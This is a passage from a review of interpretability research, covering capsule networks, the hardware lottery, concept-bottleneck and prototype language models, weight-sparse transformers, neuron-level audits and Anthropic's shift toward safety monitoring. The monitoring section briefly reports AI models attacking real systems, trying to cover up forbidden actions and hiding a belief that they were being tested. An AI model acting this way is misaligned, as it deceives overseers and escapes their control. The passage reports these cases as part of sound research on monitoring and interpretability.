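In *Capsule Network–Based Multimodal Fusion for Mortgage Risk Assessment from Unstructured Data Sources*, Tavakoli, Chandra and Bravo (2025) used capsules to predict mortgage defaults from financial news, sentiment scores and elevation maps. They describe capsule networks as "particularly suitable for tasks requiring interpretability and robustness to spatial transformations", because capsules keep track of parts and wholes. In the introduction, they list successes with medical images and text but none of the negative results.

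Later in the paper, Tavakoli and colleagues explain that their own capsules do not assume any physical relationship between parts and wholes, and that routing only adds up evidence that points the same way. This removes the reason they gave for expecting interpretability. Users can instead interpret the model through the separate sub-network and score for each kind of data, and through heat maps from Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method, but an ordinary network could have both of these features.

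The text score is also less informative than it looks, because it measures how closely the capsule vectors for two categories of news point in the same direction. It can be high when both suggest a high risk or when both suggest a low one. Tavakoli and colleagues warn that none of the scores is a calibrated probability. They report that their model beat the best alternative way of combining the data by about three percentage points on a standard measure of ranking, which is a gain in performance rather than transparency.

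*Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data* (Mohr and Frochte, 2026) describes a predictor built from many small networks, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it, with capsules used to process images and audio. Its review of capsule networks cites six studies as confirming that capsules classify images better than baseline convolutional networks, and reports no result against capsules. This may well be true of all six studies, but Gu, Tresp and Hu objected that the baselines were weak, and more wins over weak baselines do not answer that objection. The paper also suggests that capsules might help people predict how a network will treat new images, which saliency maps often fail to do, but it cites no experiment in which capsules did so.

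Two papers can't show how common this practice is. Neither is mainly about capsules, and people who borrow a design for another purpose may not follow the arguments about it. Neuronline's *Building Balanced Evidence* (2026), a notice for a Society for Neuroscience webinar, describes citation bias as rarely intentional and attributes it to how researchers search, whom they follow and which papers others recommend. A search for uses of capsules in finance or audio will mostly find other applications, and failed applications were probably never published. Still, researchers could easily notice a title like *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*.

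Corrections have spread faster among people who run the same kind of test. After researchers found that the choice of surrogate gradient could hide a spiking network's weakness, Özdenizci and Legenstein, and later Schmolli's group, attacked their own networks using several surrogates.

### Blaming the implementation

A test of a network always tests both a concept and one implementation of it. In 1906, the physicist Pierre Duhem made the same point about experiments in physics. A capsule network may fail because representing parts and wholes explicitly doesn't help, or because its routing procedure, training method or settings were bad. Defenders of the concept can therefore always blame the implementation for a negative result.

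Some simple arithmetic shows how much protection this should give. Suppose a researcher thinks that the concept has a 50% chance of being right, that any one implementation has a 50% chance of being good enough, and that a network passes its test only if both are true. After one failure, the concept's chance of being right falls to one third. After n failures by independent implementations, it is

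1 / (1 + 2ⁿ),

which is one in five after two failures and one in 33 after five. But if every implementation shares the same flaw, the later failures add nothing, and the chance stays at one third.

The published failures of capsule networks fall between these extremes, because most of the designs tested were close variants of the 2017 design. A defender can reasonably say that the evidence counts heavily against routing by agreement but much less against the idea of representing parts and wholes. Hinton moved in this direction when he proposed GLOM, which keeps the part-whole hierarchy but drops routing.

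Blaming a negative result on the implementation is most convincing when there is evidence of the fault besides the result itself. In deep predictive coding networks, for example, researchers had measured a fading error signal, which implied that a stronger signal would fix the networks. Mohammadi and Ororbia fixed them by adding direct error connections. The diagnosis was right, but the repaired network did not show that predictive coding was better than backpropagation.

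The negative results for capsule networks could similarly be blamed on the dead capsules and nearly fixed routes that Mitterreiter and colleagues found. If these faults are the cause, a network whose capsules stay active, keep their lengths when an object rotates and are routed to different parents in different images should outperform a matched baseline, and scrambling its routing shares should make it noticeably less accurate. Mitterreiter's group has shown how to measure all three properties. If such a network built a good tree but gained nothing from it, that would be evidence against the concept itself, since the implementation would have worked. Defenders would need to commit to this prediction before running the test.

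The same standard has to apply to successes, because no result can count against a concept that is credited with every success and never blamed for a failure. "Hierarchical Reasoning Model" credited its model's brain-like hierarchy with results that an ordinary transformer nearly matched. Tavakoli's mortgage model gave up the central assumption of the original capsule theory, so it could not support that theory however accurate it was.

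Claims of interpretability are especially easy to protect from negative results because they often describe what a designer meant the parts to represent. The statement that a capsule represents one object, for example, is true of the design no matter what the trained capsule does. It becomes testable only when the designer agrees that it must hold for the trained network.

### The hardware lottery

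The other defence is that promising ideas lost because the available computers did not suit them. Hooker (2020) named this effect in *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it fits the existing hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Her best example is deep learning itself. Backpropagation dates from the 1960s, and researchers had used it to train convolutional networks by 1989, but deep networks did not become popular until about 2011. Ordinary processors were poorly suited to them. These processors fetch data through a narrow channel and carry out instructions largely in sequence, while a neural network needs an enormous number of multiplications that can be done in parallel. Graphics processors, built for video games, could do that. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats.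 A year later, another team did the same with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

Anyone who blamed hardware for the failures of neural networks in 1990 would have been right. They could also have said in advance what would prove it, because the argument that neural networks needed massive parallelism had already appeared in essays from the early 1980s. When parallel hardware arrived, deeper networks did better, as that argument implied.

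Hooker suggests that capsule networks may be a later example of an idea held back by the available hardware. She draws on *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut* (2019), in which Barham and Isard describe running into this problem while researching capsules at Google. Capsule operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on graphics processors and other accelerators, which nearly all machine learning research uses.

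Engineers write and tune a small set of fast routines, called kernels, for the operations that most networks need, above all the multiplication of large matrices. Capsule layers run slowly because they instead multiply many small matrices and combine the results, and no tuned kernel does that. A researcher can let a compiler search for a fast kernel, but when Barham and Isard tried this on an ordinary convolution, an hour of searching produced code eight times slower than it should have been. A researcher can also rebuild the capsule layer from operations that already have kernels. This worked best for capsules, but it meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than the calculation required.

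Barham and Isard concluded that systems researchers keep speeding up five-year-old benchmarks while making new ideas harder to explore. Other researchers confirmed that capsules were slow and showed that some of the slowness was avoidable. Nair and Jiang's student project, *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions* (2018), made training 2.2 times faster by generating custom kernels. *How to Accelerate Capsule Convolutions in Capsule Networks* (2021) still described capsule convolutions as usually very slow and proposed two more ways to speed them up.

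### Whether slowness explains the failures

A slow chip delays a calculation without changing its result, apart from rounding. Barham and Isard's workaround copies far more data than it should, but the capsules still produce the same votes. If a team can finish training a network, slow hardware can't explain what the network does.

Teams could train capsule networks on small data sets despite the slow software. Mitterreiter's group trained 81 of them on MNIST's 28-pixel-wide digits alone. Slow software doesn't explain why these networks sent their output to the same parent capsules for every image, or why Paik's networks did as well with random routing shares as with calculated ones. Routing still helped with overlapping digits, so the experiments could evidently detect a benefit when there was one.

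*No Routing Needed Between Capsules* tests capsules without routing on MNIST. Instead of using vote matrices, it multiplies each number in a capsule by its own weight, so the numbers never mix and the network needs no routing. A simple convolutional network with these capsules was competitive with designs from Hinton's line of research. This result is evidence against routing, but not against grouping neurons into vectors.

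Slow hardware can still hurt a design's results indirectly. If every training run takes ten times as long, a laboratory with a fixed budget can try only a tenth as many settings, and fewer people will work on the design. Poor tuning can make a large difference, as Wen and colleagues found with the AdamW optimizer. A fair test would therefore give the capsule network as many tuning runs and training steps as the network it is compared with, however long they took, so that slow hardware could not explain a worse result.

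The hardware defence is stronger for large data sets, where few teams had the resources to train capsule networks properly. Even there, the difficulty comes partly from the design, because the 2017 network's routing layer would be enormous on any chip. Hooker accepts that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on machines nobody built, and she does not claim that capsules would have won on better hardware.

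None of this excuses the lack of evidence for interpretability. A causal test on a small network takes very little computing power, so hardware did not prevent Shahroudnejad and colleagues from tracing a relevance path for a few digits and then breaking it to see whether the network's answer changed.

### Rewards for claims and for tests

Commercial incentives influence which ideas get suitable hardware. Hooker put the cost of developing a new chip in 2020 at $30 million to $80 million over two to three years, and noted that the investment pays off only if the chip's intended use lasts more than three years. Chip makers therefore favour networks that already make money. Spiking networks, whose main attraction is low energy use on special chips, are at a disadvantage until someone pays for those chips. Dragon Hatchling instead used existing hardware, running its experiments on a version of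 the network rewritten for graphics processors.

A conference paper normally has to offer something new, and a new method looks better next to a weak baseline. A team that tunes the baseline carefully may find that its method no longer wins, leaving it with nothing to publish. Researchers have even less incentive to replicate earlier results, and much of the testing of brain-inspired networks was a by-product of other work. Jiang and colleagues measured how poorly JEM resisted attacks while introducing a competing model, and Mohammadi and Ororbia criticised earlier deep predictive coding networks while proposing their own. ARC Prize examined the Hierarchical Reasoning Model because the model had done well on ARC Prize's own puzzles. These tests are valuable, but rivals have a reason to look for faults, and a design with no active rivals may never be tested.

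A start-up that markets its model as transparent has even less reason to pay for a test that might go badly. Logical Intelligence says that Kona can locate its own errors, and Pathway says that BDH's synapses are readable, but customers have no standard way to check either claim. Outsiders can, however, measure a model's accuracy on public puzzles without seeing inside it, and a good score is worth advertising. That may be why an outside evaluator has confirmed BDH-CQ's score on ARC-AGI-1, while the public case for readable synapses still rests on Pathway's own examples. A shared benchmark for causal tests of labelled parts would give companies a similar reason to submit to them.

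### How much neuroscience still reaches AI

The term "brain-inspired" also carries the authority of neuroscience, a field that benefits when progress in AI is credited to it. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022) opens by calling neuroscience an important driver of progress in AI, then asks for investment in research that joins the two fields. Its 27 signatories include Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist David Sussillo, who has worked at Google Brain and Meta.

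In October 2026, Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra examined the citations between neuroscience and AI for The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI*. He found a growing but narrow connection. AI mostly supplies neuroscience with tools, and much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. He judged that the mechanisms of recent AI draw surprisingly little on neuroscience.

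Two commentaries in The Transmitter argue that neuroscience has influenced AI more than that. One argues that citations may miss ideas people carried with them when they moved between the fields. This is a good objection, because a researcher trained in neuroscience may use an idea without citing anyone. The other cites the growing number of brain-inspired AI papers and features of current AI that parallel supposed properties of the brain. This objection is weaker, since engineers can arrive at a brain-like feature on their own, as the match between attention and Hopfield networks shows.

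The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* sides with Duarte and argues that much of AI's recent success came from moving away from neuroscience and that transformers are strikingly unlike brains. The magazine's interview with Sussillo, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), also presents AI and neuroscience as having diverged. It suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term and that neuroscience may still inform AI in the long term.

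Duarte's finding about classical concepts fits the networks whose designers promised transparency. Hopfield's network of 1982 and Dragon Hatchling of 2025 both use a learning rule that Hebb proposed in 1949, and predictive coding networks build on a 1999 model of the visual cortex. A designer can borrow such an idea from a textbook and call the resulting network brain-like without a neuroscientist's agreement. Even if a neuroscientist did agree, that would not show that anyone can interpret the network.

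## Language models designed to be readable, without the brain analogy (2025–2026)

Designers can also aim for readability directly, without borrowing from neuroscience. The start-up Guide Labs has built language models whose training rewards readable parts, and OpenAI has built small ones with most of their connections removed. Other researchers have argued that ordinary transformers are much more readable than most people in the field believed, which would mean that special designs have less to offer.

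### Rudin's argument

The argument for designs like these draws heavily on Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which calls for models that people can interpret directly. Her evidence came mostly from small models of tabular data, such as criminal records, and some of her premises apply to language models better than others.

One premise is that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful. If it matched the original model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the model for 90% of people, it is wrong about the other 10%, and a reader can't tell who they are. This premise applies well to language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) lists ways explanations of ordinary language models can fail.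 A probe, which is a small classifier that looks for a concept in a model's internal activity, shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses that activity as a combination of many features, can find different features when trained from a different random starting point. A model's written reasoning may not describe the computation that produced its answer. Still, an explanation can leave out details without being wrong, and experimenters can test the details it includes by intervening in the model.

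Rudin also argued that readable models need not be less accurate, at least when the data consist of columns with meaningful names. COMPAS, a commercial score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, may draw on more than 130 factors. Rudin gave the example of a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences, which predicted rearrest about as accurately. This evidence does not carry over to language models, because text does not come with a set of named features as easy to understand as "number of earlier offences", and nobody has found a short list of rules that can produce good English.

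She expected simple models to do well because many different models usually fit the same data about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably readable. Language models also come in many equally good versions, and Madsen and colleagues point out that two models with the same accuracy can give contradictory explanations for the same input. But when every good model has billions of weights, there is no guarantee that any of them is readable. Designers still have some freedom to choose among equally good models during training, so they can add readability as a further requirement.

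Rudin's last premise concerns the people a decision affects. A defendant can notice that a three-rule list has counted one offence too many and object. People have just as much need to challenge a language model's decisions, but the model takes far more work to check.

### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs' Steerling-8B is a concept bottleneck model with 8 billion parameters. It is also a diffusion language model, which means it learns by restoring randomly hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one.

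The company first built a list of concepts. It split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and used a language model to tag them, which produced about 500 million tags. It then clustered, filtered and merged the tags into just over 33,000 concepts, each with a name, a one-sentence description and some typical words. The concepts range from broad subjects such as sports to narrow ones such as ways of counting ballots, and include styles such as sarcasm. The company then trained another model to recognise the concepts and used it to label the 1.5 trillion tokens of training data.

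An ordinary transformer processes the text, and a concept module just before the output expresses the result as a sum of concepts and a remainder. The output step is linear, so the score of every candidate token y splits in the same way:

ℓ_y = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y).

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is the remainder. Suppose the model is completing "The patient should take two" and gives "tablets" a score of 6. The concept "medication" might contribute 3.5, "instructions" 0.5 and the remainder 2. If "steps" has a score of 4, with no contribution from "medication", removing that concept lowers "tablets" to 2.5 and makes "steps" more likely. A user can suppress or strengthen a concept this way without retraining the model.

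The split is always exact, but anyone can split any list of numbers exactly. For example, the vector (3, 4) equals 3 × (1, 0) plus a remainder of (0, 4), and the sum is correct whether we call (1, 0) "sports", "cookery" or nothing. Whether the names are accurate depends on the training, so Madsen and colleagues add terms to the training loss that reward the model for matching the concept labels and for keeping the remainder small.

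They also define what they mean by inherent interpretability, in five conditions:

- The concepts must be part of the computation that produces the output.
- The explanation must predict the effect of a change before anyone makes it. If the predicted change in a score is Δ̂ and the observed change is Δ, then |Δ − Δ̂| must not exceed a stated tolerance.
- The change must be of a kind the model has met in training.
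- Each concept's description must be accurate.
- The concepts must account for at least a stated share of the prediction.

This is far more precise than most claims about brain-inspired networks, and the condition about predicted changes is a causal test written as a formula. The model automatically passes that test for changes made in the concept module, because the scores are sums. The condition about familiar changes matters when someone removes a word from the input to see whether the word affected the output. Many models were never trained on sentences with a blank in the middle, so their response to one may mean little, but Steerling-8B was trained on text with hidden tokens.

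Leakage can still violate the condition that descriptions be accurate. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a concept labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. The label would be misleading even though the model would respond to changes in "sports" exactly as predicted.

The explanation also begins late in the computation, at a concept module with only 4% of the parameters. The module can show that "medication" favoured "tablets", but not how the transformer before it computed that "medication" was relevant. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the entire model.

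### What the scaling study measured

Guide Labs trained models with compute budgets that differed by up to about a thousandfold. It trained both an ordinary left-to-right transformer and its own diffusion model, each with and without the concept module. The study therefore has both a matched baseline and an ablation, and few brain-inspired designs have had either across such a range of sizes.

In studies like this, the best number of parameters grows roughly as a power of the compute budget. The concept module shifted the exponents by a small amount that was fixed for each design, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that the penalty for interpretability does not grow with scale. This conclusion is less certain for much larger models, because the effect of even a small shift in an exponent grows with compute. A shift of 0.02, for example, would change the best model size by about 15% after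 a thousandfold increase in compute and by about 32% after a millionfold increase. The small models also predicted the loss of Steerling-8B only to within 0.11 nats (the unit of the training loss), or about 12% in perplexity, so an extra penalty of a few per cent could have gone unnoticed.

Steerling-8B was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. This shows that the model is useful, but not how much its concept module reduces performance, because training with less compute would have lowered the score anyway. The comparison of models with and without the module is better evidence of that effect.

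The most surprising claim is that the models became easier to understand as they grew. With more compute, they predicted the concept labels more accurately, separated labelled from unlabelled information more cleanly, sent more of each prediction through the concepts and matched the concepts' meanings more closely. But training rewarded much of this, and larger models are usually better at whatever training rewards, so their better label predictions are not very surprising. These measures don't show whether a person could use the concepts to understand a larger model correctly.

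Guide Labs also chose the concepts and defined the metrics. To check the labels, it had a language model and some human annotators rate each label's relevance to its passage from 1 to 5, and counted a 2 as a success. A 2 means the concept is at least minimally present, which is a low bar for a label that is supposed to explain an output. The company recognised that a language model's ratings don't show that people understand a concept, and ran a separate human study to test this. That study can validate the names, but it would take another experiment to find out whether people can use them to anticipate the model's mistakes.

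The remainder, the part of the prediction that does not go through the concepts, needs similar scrutiny. The concepts' share of the prediction rises with scale, but it may not be large, and an average can hide important exceptions. If concepts account for most of the score of ordinary words but the remainder determines whether the model gives dangerous instructions, the explanation fails where an auditor most needs it. A safety test would therefore measure the remainder separately for such outputs.

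Some open models now have trillions of parameters, more than a hundred times as many as Steerling-8B. Guide Labs calculates that the concept module would take up less than 1% of a frontier model with the same design, assuming the list stays at 33,000 concepts. Those concepts have to cover every subject, so they may be too coarse for the research-level mathematics a frontier model can do. A longer list would require more labelling and more parameters.

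### Prototypes instead of named concepts

A related design learns its own units and labels them afterwards. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, describe PRISM, from Harvard and Guide Labs. It follows what its designers call the spirit of Rudin's work, and of image classifiers that justify an answer by pointing to similar examples. The network's last hidden state z becomes

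z = Σ_i a_i p_i + r,

where the p_i are learned prototypes, r is a remainder, and only a few of the weights a_i are above zero. None is negative, so a prototype can only be present or absent.

The right-hand side always adds up to z, so writing the state in this form doesn't change the prediction. The training loss gives the prototypes their meaning. It penalises a large remainder and pulls each prototype towards the nearest piece of real text and each piece of text towards its nearest prototype. Forming prototypes is an explicit training objective in PRISM, whereas in Krotov and Hopfield's dense memories they resulted from a steeper energy function.

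Ley and colleagues trained models with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters. On average, these either beat matched ordinary models or came within 2.5 percentage points of them. In a causal test, suppressing selected prototypes removed unwanted behaviours without measurably harming the text. Using the prototypes to estimate which training examples had influenced an output was also about 500 times faster than using the usual post-hoc methods.

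The same study compared designing for readability with adding it later. Ley and colleagues attached prototypes to an ordinary, already trained model, using a collection of simple children's stories. The results were useful, but the prototypes were cleanest when the whole network learned with them from the start. This supports Rudin's view fairly directly, although only on very simple text.

### Removing most of the connections

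In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Their method, which needs neither labels nor prototypes, sets most of the weights in each matrix to zero after every training step and keeps only the largest. They used it to train small transformers on Python code, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand was left. Each neuron then had only a few connections, so researchers could follow a signal from one neuron to the next.

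The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do it. They removed a neuron by fixing its activity at its average value, so that it no longer carried information about the input. For the same performance on the tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

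One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit worked in three steps:

1. Two neurons in the first layer respond to quotation marks. One detects that there is a mark, and the other distinguishes single marks from double ones.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it.
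3. The output step turns the copied signal into the matching closing mark.

The team tested this explanation in two ways. The circuit still did the task when they removed the rest of the network, and the network failed when they removed the circuit's few connections. Very few explanations of brain-inspired networks have passed both tests.

Another circuit tracked how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. If this explanation was right, a long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. A correct explanation of a network should let people predict when the network will fail in this way.

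Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability. This is partly an instance of the hardware lottery, since graphics processors handle full matrices much better than scattered weights. The team also had trouble scaling the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them readable. Matching quotation marks is an easy task, so a small circuit for it doesn't show that a circuit for planning or deception would be small enough to follow. OpenAI has suggested using sparse models to help explain ordinary ones, and early experiments linked the two, but building a frontier model this way isn't realistic while sparse models need so much compute.

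### How readable ordinary transformers already are

All of these designs assume that an ordinary network is hard to read. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this assumption is mostly mistaken, and that he had helped spread it. Cammarata, now at the start-up Goodfire, had worked at OpenAI on some of the best-known evidence that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones.

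The most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. He also retrained the classifier at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version. This readability was a by-product of improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn.

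Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and the audit treated the two signs, or poles, separately. About 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in an earlier model, even by its most generous measure.

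The tools, the models and the standard of success all changed between 2023 and 2026, so the two percentages can't show how much any one of them contributed. Cammarata warns that his figure depends on what counts as one job and on how much weak activity is included. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and counts it as one job with offshoots. That description is reasonable, but almost any two topics have something in common, so a lenient judge could find a single job for nearly every neuron.

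Goodfire's technical paper followed in November. A stricter test of a neuron's description is whether it predicts how the neuron will respond to new text. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used descriptions of neurons to detect and simulate their activity, and compared neurons with random directions in the network. They conclude that neurons can be described concisely and behave predictably. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with ordinary neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder, so training an autoencoder may be unnecessary.

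Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. For example, one neuron adds the name "John" for two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also switched neurons off and found that it usually takes many such changes to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact.

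The number of neurons is a harder problem than their individual meanings. Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons for each token in part of a large Qwen model, and its loss rose by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold (from roughly 14,000 to 287,000, based on the models' published dimensions). Nobody could read that many labels to understand how a model processes one token, even if every label were correct.

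Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons of this kind and so about 3.3 million poles. The unexplained 3% amounts to about 100,000 poles. These counts leave out the attention layers, which move information between words.

Critics can accept many of the measurements and still reject the conclusion. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, since a person can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they work together to produce an answer. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability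 research at Google DeepMind, objected that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. Nanda's objection resembles Lipton's distinction between a model whose parts have meanings and one that a person can simulate.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons in open models by their apparent meaning and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

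This research shows that ordinary transformers also have some readable parts, so a company can no longer support a new design just by finding such parts in its own model. A fair comparison would audit the new model and a well-studied ordinary model of the same size, using the same tools and the same definition of "one job" for both. The ordinary model would serve as a baseline for readability, like the matched baselines Guide Labs used to measure the drawbacks of its concepts.

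### From complete explanations to monitoring

Two of the largest interpretability teams have stopped making complete explanations their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had aimed to break models down into interpretable components and explain how these work together, but it now prioritizes work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

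Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write is less useful for monitoring them. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside them at the time. A new architecture can't help with those investigations because the models involved already exist.

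One of Anthropic's tools translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together, one to describe a vector of activity in words and the other to reconstruct the vector from that description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the team supported these findings with other methods.

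Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations applies here. Training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than faithful description, so the two copies could in principle develop a code that misleads human readers. The team found that the descriptions still became more informative during training. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now uses monitors based on tools of this kind every day, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

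### Objective or by-product

The designs in this section and the brain-inspired ones differ most clearly in what their training required and what their designers measured.

| Design | What training required | Evidence of readability |
|---|---|---|
| Capsule network of 2017 | The right class and a good redrawing of the image | Examples of redrawn digits |
| Steerling-8B | Good text prediction, correct concept labels and a small remainder | Four metrics and a human study of the labels |
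| PRISM | Good text prediction, a small remainder and prototypes close to real text | Similarity to real text and the effects of suppressing prototypes |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Good text prediction with very few nonzero weights | Size of the smallest circuit that does a task |

The capsule network's training loss did not reward correct parse trees, and when Mitterreiter and colleagues looked for one, they found routes that hardly changed from image to image. Dragon Hatchling's training also rewarded only text prediction, and its designers looked for meaningful synapses afterwards. The medical capsules that LaLonde and colleagues trained on radiologists' descriptions are an exception, but their supervision came from the labels rather than from any resemblance to the brain.

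Readability can still arise without anyone training for it, as it did in Cammarata's improved image classifier. But he could only discover this by examining the neurons, so designers who expect readability as a by-product need to measure it just as much as those who train for it.

A network trained to satisfy a measure of readability may do so without becoming any easier to understand. This is less of a risk for weight-sparse transformers, because the team limited the number of connections during training but then tested the size of the circuits. A comparable check for Steerling-8B would use information that training never rewarded or penalised. For example, a tester could collect texts about sport and see whether a new classifier can predict the gender of the people in them from the "sports" concept alone.
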